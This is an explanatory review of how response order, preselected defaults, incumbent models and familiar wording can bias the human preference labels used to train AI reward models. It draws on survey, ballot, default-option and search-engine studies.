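# Order, default and incumbency effects in human preference labels for training AI models

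## How preference labels are made and where order, defaults and incumbents come in

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person chose. Companies and researchers who build AI chatbots collect thousands of these labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses. They then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes it as the dominant way to fine-tune language models on human preferences.

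RLHF treats a label as information about the two responses, but the label also depends on the circumstances in which the rater chose. These include which response was on the left, whether one was already selected, what the rater had judged just before, and which model the rater uses at home. If the collector shuffles the responses, some of these influences affect every model equally and mostly add noise. Others consistently help or hurt a particular model, so they look like differences in quality. Sometimes the influence may not be an error at all, since a person who favours the familiar may simply like it better.

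### From a prompt to a stored label

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison site of the same name, run by the French government, that had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting, and the site names the models only after the vote.

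Each answer on such a screen has a *slot*, which is left or right, or first or second if the answers appear one after the other. The software that assigns the slots determines whether a given model's answer is always on the left or only half the time.

Other collectors use paid raters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's software draws alternative responses from a pool of models, or produces them with expert-designed rewriting prompts, and then filters the pairs by criteria such as the difference in length or number of emojis. Trained annotators rank the remaining responses by how engaging they are. Ordinary users also supply labels. Google occasionally shows people in AI Studio, its site for developers, two responses to their prompt and asks which they prefer.

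The next step is to store the labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset of over 40,000 human comparisons. According to NVIDIA, each record holds the conversation so far, two responses, an overall preference score and the separate verdicts of up to three raters. A program in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* converts these records for training. A negative score makes response 1 "chosen" and response 2 "rejected", and a positive score does the reverse. A score of zero puts response 1 in both fields, so the pair provides no preference signal for training.

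This conversion removes the numbers 1 and 2. If they matched the responses' positions on the rater's screen, nobody can recover those positions without the original record. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form of preference data as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, with no field for either response's position.

### From labels to a trained chatbot

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Every response has a strength, or reward, r, and the chance that a rater prefers response a to response b is

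P(a over b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The formula is easiest to read in log-odds. The odds of a win are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 75 per cent chance means odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a beats b are the difference in reward, r_a − r_b. A difference of 1 gives odds of e to 1, about 2.72 to 1, and so a probability of 2.72 / 3.72, or 73 per cent. A difference of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a difference of 0 gives 50 per cent. Separate influences add up on this scale, so sports statisticians account for home advantage by adding a bonus to the home team's log-odds. The order coefficient δ can be added in the same way as a bonus for the first slot.

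Training runs the formula backwards, from observed choices to rewards. For one label the loss is

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

and the training run lowers the average of this quantity over the whole dataset. A reward model that scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one incurs a loss of 0.31 on that pair; if it scores it 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. Pairs in the wrong order therefore pull hardest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on reward differences. Since only differences enter, adding 5 to every score would change nothing, and a single score on its own has no absolute meaning.

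*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, including that the probability depends only on the reward difference and that raters have no effects of their own. The formula has no term for a response's position or for a default, so any effect these had on which response won ends up in the responses' rewards or in the noise.

The rewards come from a neural network, which can be pointwise or pairwise. A *pointwise reward model* takes in the prompt and one response and outputs a number. A *pairwise reward model* takes in two responses together and picks one. Nie and colleagues trained one of each, using the pointwise scores to guide the chatbot's training and both models to estimate win rates between versions. A pointwise model suits guiding training because it can score a response alone, whereas a pairwise model needs something to compare it with, as *Rethinking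 Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out for models that score images.

A pairwise model, like a human rater, receives its two responses in some order, so it can acquire an order effect of its own. Nie and colleagues guard against this by randomising the position of the better response in the training data, which keeps the model from learning that it tends to come first. Randomising does not correct the labels, though. If the annotators leaned towards the left-hand response, that response is still labelled "better" after the shuffle.

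In the last step, the chatbot writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company using this process with several reward signals instead of one. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the same kind of labels, a method called direct preference optimization. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, takes every reward in its RLHF stage from a ready-made public reward model. Anyone who follows the recipe inherits any habits of the raters whose labels trained that reward model, even if they collect no labels themselves.

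### Where each effect enters

An *order effect* is a change in a response's chance of winning caused by its position in the pair. It arises while the rater reads and compares the responses. For example, someone who asked for a packing list might read the left-hand answer, find it good enough and vote for it without finishing the other. This is *primacy*, an order effect that favours the first option. *Recency* favours the last, as when the second of two long answers is fresher in memory. Settling for the first acceptable answer to save effort is called *satisficing*. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) takes this idea from survey research, where eye-tracking studies show that respondents often leave some options unread. Termignon and colleagues suspect the same of some of their visitors.

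Order should matter most in a *close pair*, two responses that the rater finds nearly equal in quality. Even if order added the same 0.4 to a response's log-odds of winning in every pair, it would raise a 50 per cent chance of winning to 60 per cent, but a 95 per cent chance only to 97 per cent.

A *sequence effect* also enters during reading. It is a change in a rater's judgement caused by the items they judged earlier. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a very hateful post making later posts seem less hateful, for which there is some preliminary evidence. In a comparison task, a rater who has just read several abusive replies might choose a curt reply that they would have rejected an hour earlier. If both replies in the pair are curt, both benefit and the choice may not change, so sequence effects probably affect ratings of single responses more than choices between two. Survey researchers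 often call this an order effect too, but it needs a separate name from the effect of position within a pair, because swapping the left and right responses doesn't change which items the rater judged before.

Defaults can affect a label when the rater records the choice. A *default* is the option that the system records if the rater does nothing, or the one already marked when the rater arrives. A default effect is the extra support an option gains from being the default. For example, an interface might show another AI model's verdict as a suggestion that is already selected. Eckman and colleagues call this practice pre-labelling. It saves time, but raters can come to trust the suggestions and leave errors uncorrected.

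Incumbency begins earlier, with the decision about which responses to compare and whom to ask. The *incumbent* is the model or response already in use when a rival appears, and an incumbency effect is the advantage (or handicap) of being there first. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents an example from ChatGPT in May 2023. When users regenerated a response, the interface let them rate the new one as better, worse or the same. The original was the incumbent and was always read first, so nobody could separate incumbency from order in those votes. This is *confounding*, where a slot or default is linked to one model or response and their effects cannot be told apart. People also tend to regenerate a response because they disliked it, which counts against the original in the comparison.

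A whole model can also be the incumbent. *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the notice "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT". A user who reads that notice knows that a new version is being tested.

The last of the five, the *familiarity effect*, is a preference for an option because it resembles something the rater has seen before. It occurs as the rater reads the response, and depends on the response's wording and the rater's past experience. For example, a rater choosing between two coffee jokes may prefer the old one about the coffee that got mugged to a more unusual one about cold brew on a gap year.

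### Habit or real preference

Some votes change when the two responses swap positions, the comparisons are shuffled, or a preselected choice is cleared, even though the responses stay the same. Order, sequence and default effects therefore come from how the responses are presented. They give a developer no information about what users of the finished chatbot will like, because those users normally get one answer rather than two side by side.

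Familiarity is harder to classify because it stays with the response wherever the response appears. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, treat it as a bias, which they call typicality bias, and trace it to known habits of mind such as liking what one has often met and trusting what is easy to read. Their model splits the reward into two main parts:

reward = true usefulness + α × (log-probability of the text under a base model) + noise.

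The base model is a language model without preference training, used to measure how ordinary a text is. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, an older dataset with ratings of single responses. The two responses in each pair had equal ratings for correctness. Raters still found the more predictable response more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

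The result is solid evidence that raters reward predictable text, but weaker evidence of bias, because the more predictable of two equally correct answers may also be more useful if it is clearer or better organised. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews work showing that models often produce incoherent text when pushed to write improbable text, and that quality falls at both ends of the probability range. So α probably reflects both a habit of the rater and a real merit of the response, in unknown proportions.

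Whether a preference for the familiar counts as a bias also depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes raters who supply evidence about some fact from raters who have authority to decide, as representatives of the public, how a system should behave. A taste for the familiar distorts labels meant as evidence about which answer is better, but it is a legitimate part of a decision made by the people who will use the chatbot. A preference for whichever response appears on the left can't be defended this way, because a rater who would reverse their vote if the responses swapped sides has not decided anything about the responses themselves.

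Hiding the models' names, as compar:IA does, should remove the part of the incumbency effect that depends on the name. A regular user of a model may still recognise its style, and may have good reason to prefer that model, having learned how to work with it.

### A steady tilt and plain inconsistency

Raters also contradict themselves for no visible reason. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset in which people score AI responses, for cases where one person had rated exactly the same exchange more than once. One rater scored the chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 25 of them to the rater having no real opinion. They distinguish such answers from systematic variation, which depends on features such as wording or presentation order.

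Random errors and position bias have different effects as labels accumulate. Suppose that raters prefer response A to response B 80 per cent of the time, but a quarter of the votes are replaced by coin flips. A then wins 72.5 per cent of the votes, and collecting more makes its lead more certain. Now suppose that A and B are equally good, but raters pick the left-hand response 60 per cent of the time. If A is always on the left, it wins about 60 per cent of the votes however many are collected, and a reward model fitted to those votes would score A about 0.4 higher than B. If placement is random, A wins 60 per cent of the time on the left and 40 per cent on the right, which averages to half.

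A *swapped duplicate* is the same pair shown to a rater a second time with the slots exchanged. If the rater contradicts their first answer by picking the same slot again, that single contradiction can't show whether they chose at random or favor that slot. Many swapped duplicates can help distinguish the two. Raters who choose at random will contradict themselves about half the time, and they will pick left both times about as often as they pick right both times. Raters who consistently lean toward one slot will pick that slot both times more often than the other.

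## Evidence on order effects from surveys, ballots and product tests

Survey researchers, psychologists and political scientists were measuring order effects decades before anyone compared two chatbot responses. Their numbers don't apply directly to preference labels, because their options were mostly short phrases, names or garments, and people usually chose among more than two. But the best of these studies randomized the order, and their results range from no detectable effect to one position being chosen almost four times as often as another.

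### Why readers favour the first option and listeners the last

By the 1980s researchers had found primacy in some surveys, recency in others and no order effect in many. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) proposed that the effect depends largely on whether people read or hear the options.

People reading a printed list usually start at the top and set their own pace. The first option can become the standard against which they interpret the rest. They also think harder about the early options, because thoughts about those options distract them when they reach the later ones. This extra thought tends to help an option, since people considering a possible answer mostly think of reasons to choose it. Satisficing also favors early options, since respondents can settle for the first acceptable answer without penalty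 instead of looking for the best one.

When an interviewer reads options aloud, each new option cuts short the listener's thinking about the previous one. Interviewers usually pause longest after the last option, so it gets the most thought. In a long spoken list, people also tend to remember the first options, which have had time to enter long-term memory, and the last ones, which are still in short-term memory. Krosnick and Alwin consider memory irrelevant when the list is short or people can see it.

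They expected primacy to be strongest when the list is long and several options seem about equally good. They also expected it to be stronger among people who find the comparison hard or care little about getting it right.

### Thirteen qualities in a child

Krosnick and Alwin tested the part of their theory that concerns reading with data from the 1984 General Social Survey, a national interview survey of American adults. Interviewers showed each respondent a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked which three were the most desirable. The analysis covers 905 people who saw the standard order, which began with good manners, trying hard to succeed and honesty, and 446 who saw the same list in reverse.

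On the standard card, where good manners came first, 26.4 per cent of respondents chose it, compared with 10.1 per cent on the reversed card, where it came last. Honesty fell from 65.7 to 48.4 per cent when it moved from third to eleventh on the card, but it was the most popular quality in both orders. Consideration for others rose from 24.9 to 39.5 per cent when it moved from eleventh to third. The percentages for qualities near the middle changed little, and respondents chose one of them, getting along with other children, slightly more often when it was lower on the card.

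The same people then chose the three least important qualities, and this time order made almost no difference. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that respondents knew the list by then and had only ten qualities left to consider. The "least important" question always came second, so the result can't show whether asking for the worst option would by itself reduce primacy.

To test who was most affected, they compared respondents who had at most a high-school education and scored 6 or lower on a ten-word vocabulary test with those who had some college education and scored 7 or higher. Order significantly changed the choice of all six qualities at the ends of the card in the less educated group, but only one in the other. Unequal group sizes explain part of this contrast, but the shifts were also substantially larger in the less educated group for four of the six qualities.

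Krosnick and Alwin acknowledge in a footnote that the cards were not assigned purely at random and that people with the standard card had more education. They argue that this probably hid part of the effect. The difference in education is also unlikely to explain the main result, because it would have to lead people to prefer whichever qualities happened to be near the top of their card.

### Stockings and nightgowns

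Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found a much larger effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people's judgement of clothes through smell. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes two studies they ran in commercial premises and presented as consumer surveys. In one, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. In the other, 378 people judged four different nightgowns and chose the rightmost far more than a quarter of the time.

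The stocking test isolates the effect of order better, because no difference in quality could have influenced the choice. If its four-to-one ratio held for two AI responses side by side, the right-hand one would win 80 per cent of the time, and the order coefficient δ, the first slot's advantage in log-odds, would be −1.39. An effect of that size is probably near the upper limit for a real pair, since two responses almost always differ in something the rater cares about. The sample was also small, and Nisbett and Wilson give no margin of error.

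The preference for stockings on the right was a recency effect only if people looked along the row from left to right. Nisbett and Wilson call it a left-to-right effect, and suggest that people followed the shopper's habit of looking around first, passing over garments they saw early on the left in favour of ones they saw later on the right. If so, this was recency even though all four pairs were in view, a situation in which Krosnick and Alwin would expect primacy. But Nisbett and Wilson don't report the order in which people examined the stockings, so a simple preference for the right-hand side could have produced the same result.

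When interviewers in Nisbett and Wilson's study asked people to explain their choice, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position had played a part, virtually everyone denied it, though Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have done so to avoid looking foolish. People who compare AI responses can also be unreliable about their own choices. In an experiment in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a later page sometimes showed participants the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The 50 participants failed to notice 91 per cent of these swaps. A rater's assurance that the order made no difference is therefore weak evidence.

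### Random ballots

California provides far more data. In 1975 its supreme court struck down ballots that listed incumbents first or candidates alphabetically, and the state has since ordered candidates by a randomly drawn alphabet in each election. The draw takes place after candidates register, so nobody can decide to run because of a favorable ballot position.

In *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, Firoozi and Carney (2025) used this lottery to study about 23,000 local contests between 1996 and 2023, with more than 85,000 candidates. Among contests with the same number of candidates, those listed first received 1.5 percentage points more of the vote than the other candidates. This gap would appear if 1.5 per cent of voters picked the top name whoever it was and everyone else ignored the order. In a race between two equally popular candidates, the result would be 50.75 per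 cent to 49.25, or a δ of only 0.03.

Small shifts can still decide elections. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) estimates that being listed first raises a candidate's share of the vote by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points but their chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 points. Its 29,076 elections come from the same archive as Firoozi and Carney's, so the two studies' agreement on vote share is not an independent replication. *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2012) finds a similar increase in the chance of winning, four to five points, in California city council and school board elections.

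The raw averages in *Alphabet Soup* overstate the advantage of being listed first. Candidates in first place received 33 per cent of the vote on average and the others 22.9 per cent, but most of this ten-point gap comes from the number of candidates in each race. Only crowded races have a fifth or sixth candidate, and everyone's share is small in those races, which lowers the average for candidates not listed first.

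New York City rotated the order of candidates' names by precinct in its 1998 Democratic primary. Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, found that in 71 of 79 contests candidates did better when listed first than in any other position.

The clearest null result is for well-known parties in general elections. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, studied 473 candidates in California's statewide races between 1978 and 2002. In general elections, being listed first changed the Democratic vote by 0.05 percentage points and the Republican vote by −0.06, with standard errors of about half a point. These figures rule out a large effect but not one of less than a point. In primaries, candidates from both parties gained about two points from being listed first. Voters can use party labels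 to tell candidates apart in a general election, but not in a primary, where all the contenders share the same label.

Ho and Imai also re-examined a claim that being listed first rather than last had gained George W. Bush more than nine points in California in 2000. For statewide races, the lottery sets the order in only the first of 80 districts, and the names then move up one place from each district to the next. The share of registered Republicans varied with Bush's place on the ballot in almost the same way as his vote did. Ballot order can't have affected registrations made before the election, so the apparent effect was due to confounding, because Bush happened to be listed near the top in more heavily Republican districts. Comparing first place with all the others, instead of just the last, reduced the estimate to about one point, which was not statistically significant. Preference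 labels can be confounded in the same way if a collector rotates slots by batch and the batches differ in difficulty or subject.

| Contest | Gain from first place (percentage points of the vote) | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Statewide general elections, two main parties | about 0 | Ho and Imai |
| Statewide primaries, two main parties | about 2 | Ho and Imai |
| Mayors | near 0 | Firoozi and Carney |
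| County offices | 0.9 | Firoozi and Carney |
| City offices | 1.2 | Firoozi and Carney |
| Special districts, such as water boards | 2.0 | Firoozi and Carney |
| Public finance officers and school superintendents | up to 4 | Firoozi and Carney |

Order effects seem to be different when voters rank candidates. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, which uses survey and natural experiments on mayoral and congressional elections in 2022, finds that these voters are less influenced by specific ballot positions. But they sometimes rank in patterns, which can affect the result even when the ballot order is fully random. This is relevant to people who collect preference labels by asking raters to rank several responses at once.

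### Four explanations, applied to two long texts

Imagine a rater with two 600-word answers side by side on a screen. The rater reads English and probably starts on the left.

If raters want to save effort, the left-hand answer should win more often. In Ho and Imai's stopping rule, a voter chooses without reading on when the expected benefit of considering another candidate is smaller than the mental effort. For the rater, that effort is reading 600 words. If one rater in ten stops after an acceptable left-hand answer and the rest divide evenly, the left-hand answer wins 55 per cent of the time, a δ of 0.20. The advantage should disappear when the left-hand answer is plainly bad, and could reverse, because a rater in a hurry may reject it and choose the other without reading it. Evidence from ballots fits the idea that the first option has to be acceptable. In school-board and superintendent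 races without an incumbent, Firoozi and Carney found that being listed first helped candidates roughly twice as much if their job titles showed experience in education.

Saving effort can't fully explain these order effects. If voters simply read down the list and stopped, the last name should do worst. But in Meredith and Salant's data, the first candidate took votes mainly from those in the middle, according to Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's business school. Firoozi and Carney also found a bonus for the last name of 0.6 points in contests with five or more candidates, but little or none in contests with three or four.

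Memory is one possible reason why items at both ends of a long list have an advantage over those in the middle. A pair has no middle, and a rater won't forget that one of the two answers exists, but may forget details of the first while reading the second. This would tend to favour the second answer if the rater remembers its good points better, but hurt it if the rater remembers its mistakes better. The effect should be larger when the first answer has scrolled out of sight, and smaller when the rater rereads it. It should be largest for spoken answers, which a listener can't scan again.

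Anchoring, here meaning the use of the first option as a standard, can affect even a rater who reads every word. Extra pay or reminders to read carefully should therefore do less to reduce anchoring than to reduce effort saving. If the left-hand answer contains a worked example, the rater may expect one in the right-hand answer and mark it down if there isn't one. Krosnick and Alwin expect anchoring to favour the first option overall, but it could favour the second in a particular pair, since a careless first answer may make an ordinary second one look good.

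The last possibility is a physical habit, such as looking longer at one side or clicking the nearer button. Such a habit should favour the same side whether the answers are short or long, and whichever one the rater reads first. Evidence for a general preference for one side is mixed. People in the stockings test favoured the right, but some rating-scale results fit a preference for the left. Boise State University's *Ascending vs. descending order of response options*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment by Nicholls and colleagues in which 292 Australian students gave higher ratings when the "agree" end of the scale was on the left. That fits a leftward habit, but it also fits primacy, because people read the left-hand label first. In another experiment in the chapter, by Hartley and Betts, two of four rating scales had the word "clear" on the left. A leftward habit should have raised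 the clarity ratings on both, but only the one that also had the number 10 on the left gave higher ratings than the other layouts.

On an ordinary screen, effort saving, anchoring and a leftward habit would all favour the left-hand answer, so a collector can't tell from a surplus of left-hand wins which of them is responsible. Reading times give some indication, because a rater who votes before they could have read the second answer is saving effort or clicking from habit, though one who has read both may still be anchoring. Primacy is not certain either. Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992), in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, described the conditions for primacy and recency as poorly specified and many of the findings as apparently inconsistent.

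### When order matters more

Order has the most influence when people have little else to go on. It produced a ratio of almost four to one for identical stockings, but no detectable change for Democrats and Republicans in a general election. Preference labelling often resembles the stockings test, because many pairs of answers come from the same model or from two versions of it. Sites that hide the models' names have good reasons to do so, but this also removes the equivalent of the party label, so raters have to rely on reading the answers.

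Order effects seem to depend on how much people have to read. Meredith and Salant found that the first candidate's advantage grew with the number of candidates. A preference label involves only two options, which should reduce the effect, but each may take several minutes to read. None of these experiments varied the length of the individual options, so it is only a reasonable guess that two long texts have the same effect as a long list of names.

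Order effects probably also depend on how much the chooser cares about the result. Firoozi and Carney measured interest in each type of office by Google searches, and estimated a first-place effect of 2.3 points for the least-searched offices and roughly zero for the most-searched. Meredith and Salant found no significant difference between city councils and school boards, but neither office attracts much attention, so the two results are compatible. A paid rater working through strangers' questions has less reason to care about the answer than a visitor to compar:IA who has typed their own question. The rater may also lack the knowledge to judge a legal or medical answer, and so be in a similar position to the respondents who found the 13 qualities hard to compare.

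Labelling also goes on for much longer than voting. Eckman and colleagues point out that labellers usually judge a long series of similar items and often continue until they decide to stop, whereas a survey ends after its last question. Survey respondents take more shortcuts as a questionnaire gets longer, and some "straightline", choosing the option in the same position every time. A rater who does this can affect hundreds of labels in the same dataset, compared with one ballot for a voter.

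## Evidence on defaults, incumbents and familiar options

Incumbents, defaults and familiar options can gain support for reasons unrelated to their place in a list. Researchers have measured these advantages in choices about pensions, insurance, organ donation and search engines. They are often larger than ballot-order effects, but several of their causes are absent when someone compares two unnamed AI responses.

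### An inherited portfolio

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. In one, the student had to choose an investment for an inheritance from a great-uncle. Some students read that the inheritance was a sum of money. Others read that much of it was already in one of the investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing.

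When students chose between a moderate-risk and a high-risk company, 40 per cent of those with no existing investment chose the high-risk one. That rose to 56 per cent among those whose money was already in the high-risk company and fell to 37 per cent among those whose money was in the moderate-risk one. Across six such questions, with two, three or four options each, 46 of 66 options were most popular as the status quo, less popular when there was no status quo and least popular as an alternative to it.

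Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results in two equations:

share as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share as an alternative = 0.83 × neutral share

Two options that would split the vote evenly in the neutral version therefore split it about 59 to 41 when one of them is the status quo. That advantage is about 0.35 in log-odds, roughly ten times the advantage of being listed first on a Californian local ballot. An option that 90 per cent of people would choose in the neutral version gains less than two percentage points from being the status quo, so the status quo, like order, matters most when the options are close.

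The 59 to 41 split may partly reflect a primacy effect, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser always listed the status quo option first but varied the order in the neutral version. The choices also had no real consequences, though Samuelson and Zeckhauser argue that habit and commitment would make people favor the status quo more in real life. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication with 311 and 316 American online workers, found strong support for the effect in three of four scenarios.

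In another part of the questionnaire, the students created the status quo themselves by choosing a fleet of aircraft for an airline. After a new economic forecast, they chose again for the following year, with no cost for changing. Among 28 students whose forecast went from good to bad, 79 per cent kept the same fleet. Under the bad forecast, 57 per cent of them chose the large fleet, compared with 43 per cent of the students who received the bad forecast first. The groups are small, but the result suggests that a person's own earlier choice, such as a chatbot picked from a menu last month, can become an incumbent.

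### Defaults in 58 datasets

An opt-in form asks people to tick a box if they want to be organ donors, whereas an opt-out form makes donation the default and asks them to tick if they object. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets comparing opt-in and opt-out arrangements, with 73,675 participants. On average, the default moved the outcome by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.68, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by an average of 27 percentage points.

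Those 27 points are the difference between an option's share of choices when it is the default and its share when the alternative is the default. If the two defaults have equally strong effects, making an option the default would raise its share from 50 per cent to about 64 per cent, an advantage of 0.56 in log-odds. The corresponding difference in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments was 17 points.

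Effects varied widely around the average. The default had a significant positive effect in 46 datasets, no significant effect in ten and a significant negative effect in two. Jachimowicz and colleagues put I², the share of the variation not due to sampling error, at 98 per cent. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) contrasts this figure with earlier descriptions of default effects as "powerful and law-like".

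Part of the variation depends on how people understand the default. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation (endorsement, in Jachimowicz and colleagues' terms) or as something they already had (endowment). A third possible mechanism is ease, the effort people save by leaving the default alone. A rater who finds one response already marked as better might take the mark as expert advice, or might leave it to save effort. Endowment seems less likely, since the rater has no history with either response.

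Averages of published studies can be too high if journals prefer striking results. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this with trim-and-fill, a method that assumes studies should scatter evenly around the average and adds those that seem to be missing from one side. It added eight studies with larger effects, which raised d to 0.80. They also ran a separate test and found no significant asymmetry, but they advise caution because the test can be unreliable when results vary this much.

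Research on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented and include defaults, gives more reason for doubt. A meta-analysis of 447 nudge effects put their average at d = 0.43, as the blog Data Colada recounts. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) re-analysed those data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and concluded that no evidence of effectiveness remained after they corrected for that bias. They added that some nudges might still work, because results varied within almost every category, according to PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*. Their conclusion covers many techniques besides defaults, so it doesn't overturn the 2019 result. But the evidence that default effects exist is much stronger than the evidence for any particular size, and 27 points would be a poor forecast of a default's effect on a labelling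 screen.

### Paying people to leave Google

People may stay with an incumbent because they never think about changing, because changing is a nuisance, or because they have learned to like it and have never tried the alternative. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, separated these causes in a field experiment. They recruited American desktop users through an online survey panel and recorded their searches with a browser extension. The final sample had 1,461 people, of whom 96 per cent used Google and the rest Microsoft's Bing. The experiment assigned Google users at random to several groups, including these three:

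| What the researchers asked Google users to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose a default search engine, with guidance on how to set it | Bing's share of their searches rose from 0.7 to 1.9 per cent |
| Use Bing for 14 days for a payment, then choose again | With a $10 payment, 33 per cent of those who had switched kept Bing |
| Use Bing for two days for $10, with no later reminder | Bing's share among those who had switched was still 46 per cent after two months |

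The first group had to think about the choice and had help carrying it out, yet almost nobody switched. The inconvenience of switching therefore explains very little, and Allcott and colleagues estimate its cost at 0.4 cents per two weeks.

Inattention accounts for much of the difference between the other two groups. Both had tried Bing, but only the 14-day group had to choose again afterwards. Including people who refused the offer, Bing's share settled at 40 per cent in the two-day group and 22 per cent in the 14-day group. When the researchers later asked people in the two-day group why they were still using Bing, 42 per cent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, and 38 per cent said they preferred it. Using a statistical model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimate that 34 per cent of users never reconsider their search engine.

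Comparing the first group with the 14-day group shows the effect of learned liking, since both made an active choice but only the second had used Bing. Two weeks' experience closed about a third of the gap between people's ratings of Google and Bing. Before trying Bing, the median user of Google's Chrome browser would have needed to be paid $3.20 to use it for two weeks, compared with $2.99 afterwards. That difference is tiny, but it changed many choices because many people were nearly indifferent between the two search engines. An offer of $1 was enough to raise Bing's share to 31 per cent.

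Learned liking can come from correcting a mistaken belief about quality or from forming a habit. Of those who chose to keep Bing after the 14 days, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected and 57 per cent said they had got used to it. People could give both answers, so the survey doesn't show how much each contributed. The participants were younger and better educated than American adults in general, and the experiment left out phones, where switching may be harder.

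### What remains when the names are hidden

In a blind comparison with nothing preselected, a rater has to choose every time, so the incumbent gains no advantage from raters forgetting to reconsider. It also gains none from the effort or expense of switching if a vote for the rival takes the same single click and has no further consequences. Hiding the names also keeps most of the rater's beliefs about each company from affecting the choice.

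Even with these controls, raters can still favor a familiar style because they have learned to like it. They can also favor the current model to save effort if the interface lets them avoid choosing, for example with a tie button that leaves that model in place.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe blind taste tests of regular Budweiser and Coca-Cola drinkers. In 1980 the brewer Schlitz served its own beer and Budweiser in unmarked containers to panels of 100 people who swore they drank at least two six-packs of Budweiser a week. Between 45 and 55 per cent preferred Schlitz. In blind tests that included loyal Coca-Cola drinkers, tasters preferred the company's new recipe by a large margin. Once both recipes were on sale under their own names, the old one outsold the new by three to one.

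Both results suggest that much of the loyalty was to the brand name. But people who couldn't tell the two beers apart would also split about evenly, which could explain the beer result. AI responses are probably easier to recognise than beer in a plain cup, because raters can see their headings, length and stock phrases. If so, hiding the models' names would remove less of the incumbent's advantage than hiding the beers' names did for Budweiser.

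### Labels filled in by an AI

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on pre-labelling, in which people check a suggested answer. Each of the 2,784 online workers saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI", and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They randomly varied whether workers who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of workers would earn a bonus.

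Workers rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply a replacement. They let more errors through but wrongly changed fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed (68 per cent with the requirement and 66 per cent without it), and there was no difference in a regression that adjusted for the workers' characteristics. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. For preference labels, it would be risky to ask raters for a written reason only when they disagree with the suggested winner, because agreeing would take less effort and there is no gold standard for preferences that would expose the errors.

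About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more of the errors and were more accurate, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so another difference between the groups may explain the result. Still, two teams of raters could produce different labels from the same suggestions because one team trusts AI more.

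The experiment doesn't measure how strongly a suggestion attracts raters, because it had no group that filled in the figures without one. Workers also had to mark each suggestion themselves, so the suggestions were not strictly defaults. The result may not transfer to preference labels, because these figures had a right answer and a choice between two responses often doesn't.

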